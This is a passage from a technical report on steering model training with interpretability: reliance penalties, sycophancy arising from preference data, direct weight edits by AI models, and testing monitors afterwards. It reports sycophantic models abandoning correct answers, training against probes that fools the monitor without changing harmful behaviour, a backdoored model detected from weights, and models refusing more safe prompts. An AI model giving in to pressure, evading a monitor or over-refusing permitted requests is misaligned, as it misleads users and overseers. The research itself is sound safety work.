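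The second condition fails for shortcuts like the surgeons' ink, which improve prediction on the training distribution. Suppose the task loss alone is lowest at a style weight of 0.5 and rises as ½(w₂ − 0.5)² on either side. Adding the penalty λ × w₂² moves the minimum to 0.5/(1 + 2λ), which is 0.17 for λ = 1 and 0.02 for λ = 10. The weight never reaches zero, and each increase in λ lowers accuracy on that distribution, so the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

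An older variant penalises the slope of the loss instead of the slope of the score. In the essay scorer, the loss changes with style at a rate of (output − 1) × w₂. At (0.5, 0.5) the output is 1, so the rate and the penalty are both zero, even though half of the score still comes from style. A penalty on the loss slope therefore stops working once the model fits its training data.

None of the versions of the penalty stops the model from relying on a substitute that the developer has not named. If length always equals style in the training cases, penalising style alone gives weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5), the same result as blocking the gradient.

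### Birds on the wrong background

The bird experiment has the same structure as the essay scorer. In all 2,066 training pictures, the background predicts the label. Fel and colleagues used DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, and tested it on 256 new birds, each shown on both land and water. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. A model that used only the background would misclassify every waterbird over land, so this one had probably learned to use both the bird and the background. A penalty at the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to a three-run average of between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the attribution method. This is about what training on balanced pictures achieves. Penalties at an intermediate layer did less well, reaching 85.9% with gradient × input and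 93.8% with shuffle.

These figures come from training the whole network and re-estimating the background direction as it changed. When the researchers froze the encoder and trained only the readout, every penalty scored above 94%. Methods that delete the background from the activations did about as well, so the penalty's advantage in that setting is that it leaves the background readable.

The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of attribution method. In a comparison using a frozen encoder and gradient × input, worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the penalty used a difference of means and about 80% when it used the direction of a logistic probe. With a least-squares probe, it was 61% for a linear readout and 63% for a nonlinear one.

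The earlier example with two activations shows why. One unit had a slope of zero along the best detector's direction, yet its output rose whenever the concept appeared. A penalty along the detector's direction would not affect that unit, but a penalty along the difference of means would.

The 64 pairs of pictures used to find the background direction needed no bird labels, but the researchers had to control the background. If someone had also labelled the birds, half of the pictures would have been the counterexamples that the training set lacked, and adding them to the data might have been enough without the penalty. The penalty is therefore most useful when contrasting examples are easy to produce but hard to label for the task, or when the contrast comes from a different kind of data.

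A rule can also depend on what an image contains. Fel and colleagues trained readouts to recognise English springer spaniels, and one rule was to rely on the tongue when it is visible and on the ears otherwise. They applied each penalty only when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for the context was active, so no one had to annotate tongues. Heat maps of the image regions behind each decision matched the rule. In a similar experiment with golf balls, the rule was to rely on the tee if there was one, and they ran a stronger test by covering parts of the image. When a tee was present, covering it lowered the score for "golf ball" by about 27%, and covering the ball lowered the score by about 7%.

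### Chest X-rays, with an agent choosing the features

The researchers knew the shortcut in the bird pictures because they had created it. For chest X-rays, they tested whether a language model could find the shortcut in a classifier trained to detect a collapsed lung. They selected 1,152 training images from CheXpert, a large public collection, so that 576 showed a collapsed lung with a chest drain and 576 showed neither. Training changed only a linear readout on top of RAD-DINO, a frozen encoder for radiographs.

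The selection of features had four steps:

1. The researchers trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the encoder's activations and kept the 120 features that best separated the two kinds of training image.
2. For each feature, Claude Opus 5.5 received the five X-rays on which it was most active, with the active regions highlighted, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to be a shortcut.
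3. The features rated 8 or higher served as a substitute for drain labels. The researchers ranked a separate set of images by how active these features were, and compared the top 40% with the bottom 40% among patients with a collapsed lung and among patients without one.
4. The difference of means gave the first direction to penalise. Further directions captured the other ways in which high-ranked and low-ranked images differed.

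They ran this with two prompts. The first described the problem with chest drains and led to 24 features. The second mentioned only cues that are not themselves evidence of a collapsed lung, and led to 38 features, 18 of which were also on the first list. The second list also included features for electrodes, text printed on the image and the image's borders.

Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same readout trained on balanced data. Penalising one direction computed from real drain labels closed most of this gap. Several penalties, including gradient and gradient × input, matched or exceeded 56.0% when they used the directions derived from the agent's choices. The paper shows the individual scores only in a bar chart, without exact values.

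Each of the four test groups contained only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the sampling error on 56% is about 10 points. A small lead over balanced training is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, though the recovery from 33.3% is more convincing. Even the balanced model performs poorly, getting 11 of the 25 patients in its worst group wrong.

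The procedure also depended on drain labels more than Fel and colleagues' term "autonomous" suggests. The agent never saw these labels, but the researchers used them in two places. The images they ranked in the third step came from a set of 600 balanced by disease and drain. They also chose the settings, including the number of directions, by worst-group accuracy on validation patients whose drain status they knew. A hospital where every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain would have neither a balanced set nor such a validation set.

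Eight directions worked better than one. Capturing the drain may take several directions, because it can enter from either side and follow different courses. Alternatively, the agent may have found other shortcuts besides the drain. In either case, a single direction would have missed part of what the readout used, just as the penalty on style missed length.

Selecting unwanted features by reading their descriptions goes back at least to *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which introduced SHIFT. In this technique, a person inspects the features that a classifier uses and deletes those that look irrelevant to the task. One test, similar to the résumé screener, used a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, found that it also worked to remove gender-related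 words from the biased training set, which is much simpler. The resulting classifier was 92.7% accurate on unbiased data, compared with 89% for one trained on unbiased data from the start. Success on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a developer needs access to the model's internals. For X-rays, the comparable fix would be to mask the drain in the image, which is harder than deleting words but possible.

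### Sycophancy that no single example teaches

Such masking is not possible when the training data do not visibly contain the concept. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this in OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. The researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected with one of eleven replies, which ranged from "Are you sure?" to a flat demand for a correction. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after direct preference optimisation (DPO).

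The likely cause is how the preference data was made. In almost half of the 260,000 pairs, the language model Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Larger models often gave in more readily on this test, and Qwen3-32B did so 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposed that preference training teaches a model the relative difference between paired answers, so even weak chosen answers can improve it. By the same reasoning, DPO moves the model towards whatever distinguishes Qwen3-32B from Qwen3-0.6B, including its greater tendency to give in to objections, even if no training example contains an objection.

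The strongest evidence comes from swapping the labels. Training on these pairs with their original labels produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, up from 12% before DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts and answers but labelled the small model's answers as chosen and the large model's as rejected, the trained model gave in 0.6% of the time. They also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers, and the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation among the trained models. Imitating the chosen answers without any rejected ones produced less than half of DPO's increase, which also suggests that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters.

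Searches of the data found almost no sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 of them. Chosen answers agreed with the user's stance 5.9% of the time and rejected answers 6.4%. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the rejected one almost nine times in ten. In Fel and colleagues' study, a language-model judge marked less than 1% of the data as sycophantic, and it marked more rejected answers than chosen ones.

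### Why filtering and reward shaping did little

Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs with the probe method that Xiao and Aranguri had used on OLMo 2. Removing up to 60,000 of them did not reduce sycophancy. In OLMo 2, removing 30,000 pairs had cut the unwanted behaviour by 63%, but in some of that model's training pairs, a harmful answer was openly preferred to a refusal.

The size of the dataset helps explain the failure. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the Qwen portion were enough to produce the full rise in sycophancy. Removing 60,000 of 260,000 pairs leaves 200,000, so a filter can succeed only if the effect is concentrated in the pairs it removes. The effect does not seem to be concentrated in this way. Another selection method picked the 25,000 pairs that should have increased sycophancy the most, but under OLMo 3's usual settings they increased it no more than 25,000 random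 pairs did.

Fel and colleagues built a better sycophancy direction and got a small but statistically significant reduction in sycophancy by filtering out 30,000 pairs. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, an Alignment Forum post, describes a similar problem in supervised fine-tuning, where filtering for broad behaviours often did worse than removing examples at random.

Reward shaping, which subtracts a concept score from the reward as in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, has a related weakness. In a preference pair, only the difference between the two answers' scores affects training. If the chosen answer scores 0.31 for sycophancy and the rejected answer 0.30, the penalty changes the pair's reward difference by only 0.01 times the penalty's strength. Fel and colleagues suspect that filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting all failed for this reason, since each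 needs some trace of the behaviour in the examples, but they did not test this explanation separately.

A developer who can regenerate the answers can instead take the chosen and rejected ones from models with similar rates of sycophancy, or let a judge pick them from a large pool of models, as Blank and colleagues recommend. Part of OLMo 3's data was made with such a pool, and training on that part alone produced less than half of the full increase in sycophancy. This approach addresses the cause directly, but the developer must know in advance which trait to compare between the models generating the answers.

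### Penalising the preference margin

For DPO, the penalty limits how much the preference margin depends on the activation along the sycophancy direction. This margin measures how much more strongly the model favours the chosen answer than the rejected one. The penalty can be large even when neither answer looks sycophantic, because it measures how much the margin depends on that activation rather than how much the two answers differ in sycophancy.

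Fel and colleagues first needed a direction that controlled the behaviour. For challenged questions, they took the difference between the model's mean activations on replies that gave in, beginning with an apology, and on replies that stood firm. Steering along this direction moved the share of changed answers anywhere between 0% and 90%, while a random direction lowered it only to 43%. They computed the direction on the model before DPO, so they did not have to train a sycophantic model first. Unlike in the bird background case, they needed some knowledge of the unwanted behaviour to build these contrasts, including what giving in looks like.

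The aim was a model as resistant to pressure as the one before DPO and as capable as the one after it. With gradient × input, the 7-billion-parameter model came close, keeping sycophancy near its pre-DPO level and the average over six benchmarks near the ordinary DPO result. Preventative steering along the same direction had moderate success. Filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting only traded one aim against the other, and did no better than lowering the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate is a useful comparison because any method that makes the model learn less from DPO will also make it less sycophantic.

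The researchers then applied the penalty to a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, with similar results. The evidence is weakest for the largest model, because ordinary DPO had raised its sycophancy less. The penalty therefore had a smaller increase to prevent, and the error bars were wider relative to that increase.

They also looked for where in the network the penalty had acted. They took the ordinary DPO model and replaced five consecutive blocks of layers, ending at or just after the penalised layer, with the same blocks from the penalised model. This alone achieved up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy, and the benchmark average stayed within 0.6 points of the DPO model's. So training had mostly changed the layers just below the penalty.

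Other reliance penalties, including shuffle, failed on sycophancy much as reward shaping did. On the bird pictures, the order was reversed at the intermediate layer, where shuffle did best and gradient × input did worst. The proof that all versions agree applies only to linear readouts on fixed activations, and a language model in training has neither. A developer therefore can't assume that a version that worked on one task will work on another.

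### How the researchers chose λ

For the sycophancy penalty, Fel and colleagues tried values of λ between 0.1 and 1 and compared the trained models on sycophancy and the benchmarks. The best values for the three model sizes were within a factor of ten of each other. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to find λ on a small model and reuse it on a large one, although three sizes from one model family are limited evidence. For the chest X-rays, the researchers chose λ by worst-group accuracy on the validation patients.

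Both procedures need a test of the behaviour itself. The penalty's value during training is a poor guide because it can fall when the concept moves to a direction that the penalty does not cover. Each candidate λ also requires another training run, so trying several takes a lot of compute for a large model.

The test used for sycophancy starts from questions the model has answered correctly and counts how often it abandons the right answer. A model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score, even if it ignored users who were right. A developer who raises λ until sycophancy disappears should therefore also measure how often the model accepts a valid correction.

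Goodfire's researchers ran all of these penalty experiments. Blank and colleagues provide independent evidence for the rise in sycophancy, its cause and the failure of filtering, but they did not test a reliance penalty. Others could try to repeat Goodfire's result, because Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, publishes the preference data and the intermediate versions of the model. Few developers release both, and Blank and colleagues say this is why their analysis covers only two model families.

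## Editing weights directly

In a direct weight edit, the developer computes new values for chosen parameters and writes them into the model, rather than adding a reliance penalty and using gradient descent to find weights that satisfy it. Unlike a gradient step, an edit can come from any calculation, and it takes effect immediately.

A weight edit stays in the model's file, unlike steering, which ends when the developer stops adding the vector. The edit also applies to every input the model processes with the changed weights, including inputs the developer never considered.

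Editing a model's weights can have the same effect as editing its activations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.1, so it adds (0.6, −0.3) to the next layer's input. Doubling the activation while the model runs changes this to (1.2, −0.6), and so does doubling the two weights once and saving them.

Goodfire gave MIT Technology Review two examples involving individual neurons. One was a neuron in Qwen 3 linked to the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, changing a neuron flipped a model's answer about disclosure nine times in ten. Changing either activations or weights could flip an answer, so the result doesn't show which one Goodfire changed. Both models had already been trained, so the examples also don't show whether such a change would last through further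 training.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), the starting point for much of the work on direct editing. To change the location a model gives for the Eiffel Tower, for example, ROME edits one matrix in one of the model's MLPs, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention.

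The method treats this matrix, W, as a lookup table. The activations entering it at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" form a key k\*, and the matrix returns the value Wk\*, which influences what the model says about the tower. ROME first uses gradient descent to find a new value v\* that would make the model answer "Rome". It then calculates the new matrix directly:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) × rᵀ

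r = C⁻¹k\* / (k\* · C⁻¹k\*)

C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys from a large sample of ordinary text. The change is called rank-one because it is a column multiplied by a row. The row r measures how strongly an input resembles the Eiffel Tower key, and the edited matrix adds the column to its output in proportion to that resemblance.

For a small example, let W be the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which returns every key unchanged. The subject has the key (1, 1), and the new value should be (1, 3), so the edit must add (0, 2) to the output for that key. In ordinary text, the square of a key's first entry averages 4, the square of its second entry averages 1, and the two entries are uncorrelated. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), and r is (0.2, 0.8). The edited matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6), and it returns (1, 3) for the subject.

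Another subject, with the key (1, 0), had the value (1, 0) before the edit and has (1, 0.4) after it. Without C, r would have been (0.5, 0.5) and the other subject's value would have become (1, 1). ROME therefore reduces side effects on common keys by putting more of the change in directions that are rare among keys from ordinary text, although the values for keys that do lie in those directions change more.

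Even after a successful edit, a model makes only some of the inferences a person would draw from the new fact. Meng and colleagues noted that the stored associations run in one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in a new city may not name it when asked about that city's landmarks.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They ran the model on a factual sentence, then ran it again with noise added to the subject so it no longer gave the right answer. They then restored activations from the first run, one place at a time, to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring MLP activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, had a strong effect.

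Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They edited facts at many layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The two were largely unrelated, and the tracing result added almost nothing to predictions of an edit's success that already accounted for the layer.

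Causal tracing finds where the model currently gets its answer, but an edit to a different layer can override that answer, partly because layers add their contributions together. Suppose an early layer adds 1 to the model's preference for Paris over Rome, and a later layer adds 0. Tracing would correctly find the fact in the early layer. But changing either the early layer's contribution to −1 or the later layer's to −2 would bring the total to −1 and reverse the preference.

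### Many edits in a row

A developer will usually have more than one fact to correct, and edits can interfere with each other. In the matrix example, suppose a second edit restores the other subject's value to (1, 0). The same formula gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2.6). The first subject now gets (1, 2.6) instead of (1, 3), so the second edit has undone a fifth of the change made by the first.

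Calculating both edits together avoids this, because the rows (1, 0) and (0, 3) satisfy both. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, edits thousands of facts in one joint calculation and spreads the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts each new edit to changes that leave a set of protected keys nearly unaffected. In two dimensions, protecting (1, 0) leaves one direction free. Each additional independent key a developer protects leaves less room for the next edit.

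*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods succeeded on only 38.5% of single edits in realistic use, compared with 96.8% in earlier evaluations. One major cause of the gap was that the earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer token by token instead of letting it write its own. When the researchers applied edits one after another, the methods failed badly within 1,000 edits.

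### GPT-6 Astra edits a reasoning model

ROME needs a person to specify the fact and the procedure. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra worked out the edits itself. The researchers call it a blog post, according to Willison (2026), though it resembles a paper.

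Its main subject was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that reasons before answering and often repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Astra had a Python environment, the model's weights and 50 batches of practice problems to run the model on, but it could not use gradients. Inc. Russia reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the activations, written by the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. Astra changed 131,072 weights in those MLPs, or 0.016% of the total. The score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33.1%. Scores also rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

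Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the published weights with the originals and recovered the exact form of the edit. In each layer it affects the outgoing weights of 64 neurons:

new W = W − 6 × u × (uᵀW)

Here u is the repetition direction, with length 1. Subtracting the component along u once would remove it, as in concept ablation, but the edit subtracts it six times, which reverses it and makes it five times as large. If these neurons used to write 0.1 along u, they now write −0.5. The edit therefore pushes the model away from the direction associated with looping.

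The gain did not require new mathematical ability. With its thinking mode turned off, the unedited model scored 41.0% in Syed's tests, so changing that one setting would have produced most of the improvement without the edit. Takehi and colleagues say the edit lets the model finish answers it could already work out. Their control experiment supports this. Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, improved only from 6.8% to 7.7%, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report.

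### The same fault, repaired in three places

Unlike the MIT post, Syed also compared the method with ordinary gradient training of an equally small set of weights. Syed selected the weights with the largest gradients and trained only those, using the model's own correct answers to practice problems, rewritten so that the reasoning ended properly. This took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor, and fifty examples were enough.

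The table gives MATH-500 results with the MIT team's limit of 32,768 tokens. Unfinished answers count as wrong.

| Edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights edited | Correct | Hit the limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 131,072 | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Gradient training, small | 1,398 | 45.7% | 11.5% | 6,861 |
| Gradient training, large | 139,750 | 45.6% | 16.2% | 7,501 |
| Astra's edit plus the large one | 270,764 | 49.7% | 0.5% | 4,382 |
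| Astra's edit plus the large one at half strength | 270,764 | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |

Astra's edit did better than either trained edit at this limit, and combining it with gradient training gave the best result. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, however, Astra's edit scored 6.7% and the small trained edit scored 39.5%.

Syed's random controls make the 0.016% figure weaker evidence of precision. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights barely helped, but training 139,750 random ones worked about as well as training the ones with the largest gradients. For this fault, it hardly matters which weights are chosen when the set is as large as Astra's edit, at least when gradient descent sets their values.

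The small trained edit was concentrated in the first three layers. Much of it affected the outgoing weights of a few activations that hardly vary between inputs. If an activation is always about 2, for example, changing its outgoing weights adds nearly the same vector every time, as a steering vector does. Syed confirmed this on a version of the edit confined to four such activations. On 96 problems, the original model scored 11.5%, the edited model scored 42.7%, and the original model with three fixed vectors added scored 45.8%.

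Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the MIT experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor. With 50 batches of practice problems, Claude raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 58.1%, but its edits acted at the model's output. It changed the probability of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning, and it rescaled the last layer's activations, which made the choice of each token more random. The rescaling alone accounted for about a third of the gain in mathematics and nearly all of the gain in following instructions. A developer could get the same effect as the rescaling by raising the sampling temperature, which doesn't require access to the weights.

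Three different edits, in the early layers, the middle layers and the output, therefore reduced the same fault. Hase and colleagues found the same pattern for edits to facts. An edit that works is weak evidence that the editor has found the cause. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) adds that an editor may have found a working edit by search, without understanding the network, and Astra had 50 opportunities to test its ideas.

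### The driving controller

In another MIT experiment, Astra had to edit a network without running any tests. The network controlled a simulated car in Kinetix, a physics environment, and the car drove into a ramp and stalled. Astra read the network's 171,664 weights as text and changed 3.5% of them in a single reply. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

Kundu got similar results with Claude on different networks. One controlled a car that has to build momentum to climb a hill, and its success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Another controlled a lunar lander that hovered instead of landing, and its success rate rose from 0% to 85.6%. Both repaired networks implement textbook controllers, so Claude may have replaced much of the learned strategy with one it already knew. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites work by Lehmann in which Astra rebuilt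 the strategy when repairing game-playing networks, while Claude made small edits.

This may not matter for a controller, as long as the new strategy works, but it matters more when a developer wants to change one behaviour and keep everything else the network learned.

### What the Alan Turing Institute reproduced

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) reported a three-day replication at the Alan Turing Institute in London. They tested two related abilities, writing new networks and reading existing ones, but did not rerun the Qwen edit or the car repair.

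Both results reproduced. Astra wrote three networks for the game Breakout that scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the MIT post. It wrote equally good networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, so it was not recalling stored weights. The networks behaved like compiled programs. Two language models translated one of them into Python code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

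Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits, a task with no such simple program. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and ordinary training gives 97%. This suggests that writing weights directly suits tasks whose solution someone could state as rules, which excludes most of what large language models do.

The reading tests are more relevant to safety. Astra received the weights of two small language models, one of which the researchers had trained to produce gibberish after a trigger word. When they mixed the poisoned data in throughout training, Astra picked the poisoned model in 10 of 10 attempts. When they added the poisoned data in extra training afterwards, it succeeded in 7 of 10, a score it could have reached by guessing. It never identified the trigger or described the harmful behaviour. A developer could reject a model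 on this evidence but would not know what to edit.

The MIT post reported a similar limit. Astra could not identify which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M was sycophantic from the weights alone, but it succeeded when it also had their attention patterns. Claude chose correctly in all six of Kundu's attempts, with the vocabulary provided. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Fazl Barez of Oxford, who led the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, suggests that Astra's abilities probably come from training on earlier experiments by human researchers.

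### Side effects and further edits

The available tests of Astra's edit show modest side effects. In Syed's tests with thinking turned off, the edited model's mathematics score fell from 41.0% to 37.2%, which could be chance, and its programming score rose slightly. But a broader benchmark, *WeightBench* (2026), found that language models still can't patch large language models precisely enough to avoid risking catastrophic damage to other abilities.

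*Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) reports five attempts to improve the patched Qwen model's spatial reasoning with further edits. None helped. In one, Astra edited another 85,519 weights, and the model's scores fell from 34 to 31 correct out of 128 on one test and from 69 to 65 out of 200 on another. A random change of matched size gave 26 and 67. These differences are too small to show harm, but they give no sign that the first success could be repeated reliably. The looping fault may have been unusually easy to edit, since a single push in the right direction relieved it.

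### When training continues after an edit

If training resumes after an edit, gradient descent can change the edited weights again, as it did in the essay scorer.

How much a training step disturbs an edit depends partly on the overlap between keys. For a matrix W, a step on an example with key k changes the output for the edited subject by

−η × (k · k\*) × (gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output for k)

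If the keys are perpendicular, the step does not affect the edited output through this matrix. If they overlap, it may strengthen or weaken the edit, depending on the example. New text that repeats the old fact has nearly the same key, so training on it directly counteracts the edit.

Freezing the edited matrix does not fully protect the edit, because training earlier layers can change the key. In the matrix example, suppose the subject's key drifts from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5). The edit originally added 2 to the second output. It now adds 2 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1.2, which is 40% less.

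*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that factual edits decayed during later fine-tuning, and that AlphaEdit's edits decayed more than MEMIT's. Training only the unedited layers also damaged the edits, as would happen if the keys drifted.

Syed's combined models offer indirect evidence about whether Astra's edit would survive further training. The large trained edit shares only 58 weights with Astra's edit, yet adding it at full strength cut the median answer length from about 23,000 tokens to 1,068. Syed had trained that edit on the original model, so this did not test continued training on the edited one, but it shows that later changes elsewhere in the network can largely override an edit's effects. A developer who edits a model before another stage of training therefore needs to repeat the behavioural tests afterwards and may have to reapply the edit.

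### Choosing between an edit and retraining

An edit is attractive when the fault is narrow and retraining is impractical, for example because the developer has no suitable training data or no simulator for a controller to practise in. The developer can also undo an edit easily by restoring the old values. Undoing retraining means returning to an earlier version of the model, which discards everything else the model learned in the meantime.

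Saving time and money is a weaker argument for editing weights directly. ROME's calculation is fast, but Astra's session on Qwen took most of a day, while Syed's gradient training took minutes once the examples existed. But Kundu's ten experiments cost only $83.38 in total for Claude usage. For small controllers, where one reply was enough, editing may well be cheaper than further training.

When a model lacks an ability altogether, the evidence favours training it over editing its weights. Kundu's attempts to edit Gemma 3 270M were no more successful than the original attempts, and the best estimate of their effect was a loss of 0.8 percentage points.

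## Checking that the behaviour changed and the monitor still works

The measures usually given as evidence that an edit worked, such as a lower penalty or a higher internal reward, are a poor guide to the model's behaviour because training optimised them directly.

The harmfulness test that Fel and colleagues ran on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B shows how the number and the behaviour can separate. One of the losses they tried charges each token of an answer

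cost = max(0, 1 + probe score)

A token with a score of 2 gets a penalty of 3. As with the reward penalties, training can lower this penalty by changing the text or by shifting the activations, here until the score is −1.

This test revisits work by Libon and colleagues, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), in which training against a frozen probe moved the activations across the probe's boundary. The loss could then fall without any reduction in harmful compliance. Fel and colleagues saw a similar stall with a fixed probe, as harmfulness on JailbreakBench fell only from about 0.7 to between 0.53 and 0.62. Their training code also ignored tokens whose activations were more than twice the usual length. Long training against the probe pushed tokens past that limit, so they no longer added to the loss.

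A developer therefore needs separate tests, in roughly this order:

1. behaviour on cases that played no part in training or tuning
2. swaps that change only the concept
3. other tasks where the same behaviour could appear
4. general ability and side effects
5. repeated training runs with different random seeds
6. the monitor

The monitor comes last because testing it requires examples that the developer has already labelled by other means.

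### Behaviour on new cases

Held-out cases should be ones that the developer used neither to train the model nor to choose which version to keep. In the harmfulness test, Fel and colleagues kept only versions of the model that answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts. The Mistral version they chose answered exactly 80% of these, down from 98% before training. The share fell more on the safe prompts that they had not used for the choice, from 91% to 67%.

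The tests should also vary in form. One of the baselines, RAFT, repeatedly trains the model to imitate the least harmful of several answers it has written. This lowered Mistral's harmfulness score from 0.70 to 0.27. When the researchers started each answer with a few compliant words and let the model continue, the RAFT model scored 0.74, the original model 0.81, and the model trained with a reward from a frozen copy 0.04. RAFT therefore seems to have taught the model mainly how to begin a refusal.

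Swapping one feature of the input tests more directly whether the model relies on it. The bird test showed each test bird on both backgrounds. When a clean swap is impossible, the developer can cover part of the input instead. Fel and colleagues trained one chainsaw classifier to rely on the saw and another to rely on the wood. Covering the wood lowered the second classifier's score by about 75%, while covering the saw barely changed it. They also covered areas of equal size elsewhere in the picture, because hiding any part of an image might lower the score.

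The swap should change the input. Swapping only the activation along the penalised direction largely repeats the training penalty, and would miss a concept that the model now represents in another way. The developer should also record the size of each resulting change, because increases and decreases can cancel out in an average.

Testing the model on a different task then shows how far the new behaviour generalises. The Countdown models passed this check because they also left the forbidden file alone in chess. Testing should also include the original training context, since Grant and colleagues found that much of the evil persona that remained appeared only in that context.

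### General ability and side effects

Standard benchmarks can miss damage to behaviours close to the edited one. The Mistral model with the frozen reward kept 98% of the original model's utility score but refused many more safe requests. A developer who suppresses one behaviour should therefore test the model on similar but harmless requests, such as safe questions that mention weapons.

Another approach is to measure where the model's predictions have changed. Prasad and colleagues compared next-token probabilities before and after RLFR, their method for reducing hallucinations. The divergence was 10–20% larger on false claims than on true ones. They read this as a sign of a targeted change, but the predictions had changed nearly as much on true claims, and the results varied considerably between runs.

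Some side effects may be predictable before the intervention. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied 300 sparse autoencoder features in each of four language models. When a developer steers with a small push along one feature's direction, the effect on any later feature is approximately

change in later feature ≈ steering strength × (later feature's sensitivity · steering direction)

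Steering will disturb many other features if its direction overlaps with the directions they respond to. A developer may be able to find some of this overlap without steering, by comparing the stored directions and checking how often features are active together.

Duan measured stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently steering changes the model's output in the same direction across contexts, measured as an average absolute cosine between 0 and 1. Collateral is the number of later features that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the output. Duan then fitted a simple regression on some features and used it to rank others from likely clean to likely messy. The table gives the average results when Duan steered with the ranked features on new text.

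| Model | Stability, clean group | Stability, messy group | Collateral, clean group | Collateral, messy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The ranking significantly improved stability in GPT-2 and Pythia, and collateral in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama. The improvement in Gemma was small and may partly reflect differences in how strongly the features affected the output.

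The best single predictor of collateral effects also differed between the models. In GPT-2 it was crowding, meaning how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours' directions. In Llama it was the feature's direct effect on the output. A developer would therefore have to refit the predictor for each model. The method is better suited to choosing between candidate directions than to approving a trained model, because each group had only 25 to 32 features and the steering was applied to finished models.

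### Repeating the training run

A large test set reduces uncertainty about one trained model, but gives little information about what the same procedure would produce in another training run. On Countdown, filtering worked in one of three runs, so a developer who had tried it only once might have concluded either that it worked or that it was useless.

If a method fails in a third of runs, a single run succeeds with probability 2/3, and three runs all succeed with probability 8/27, or about 30%. Three successes out of three are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 63%. With ten successes out of ten, that upper limit falls to 26%.

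Few monitor results meet this standard. Fel and colleagues averaged three runs for most of the bird and Countdown experiments, but used only one run for each harmfulness setting and one for the sycophancy monitor.

### Five levels of monitoring

When a monitor fails after training, the model may have lost the concept, or it may now represent the concept somewhere the monitor doesn't measure. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring, and each successive level lets the developer change more of the original detector.

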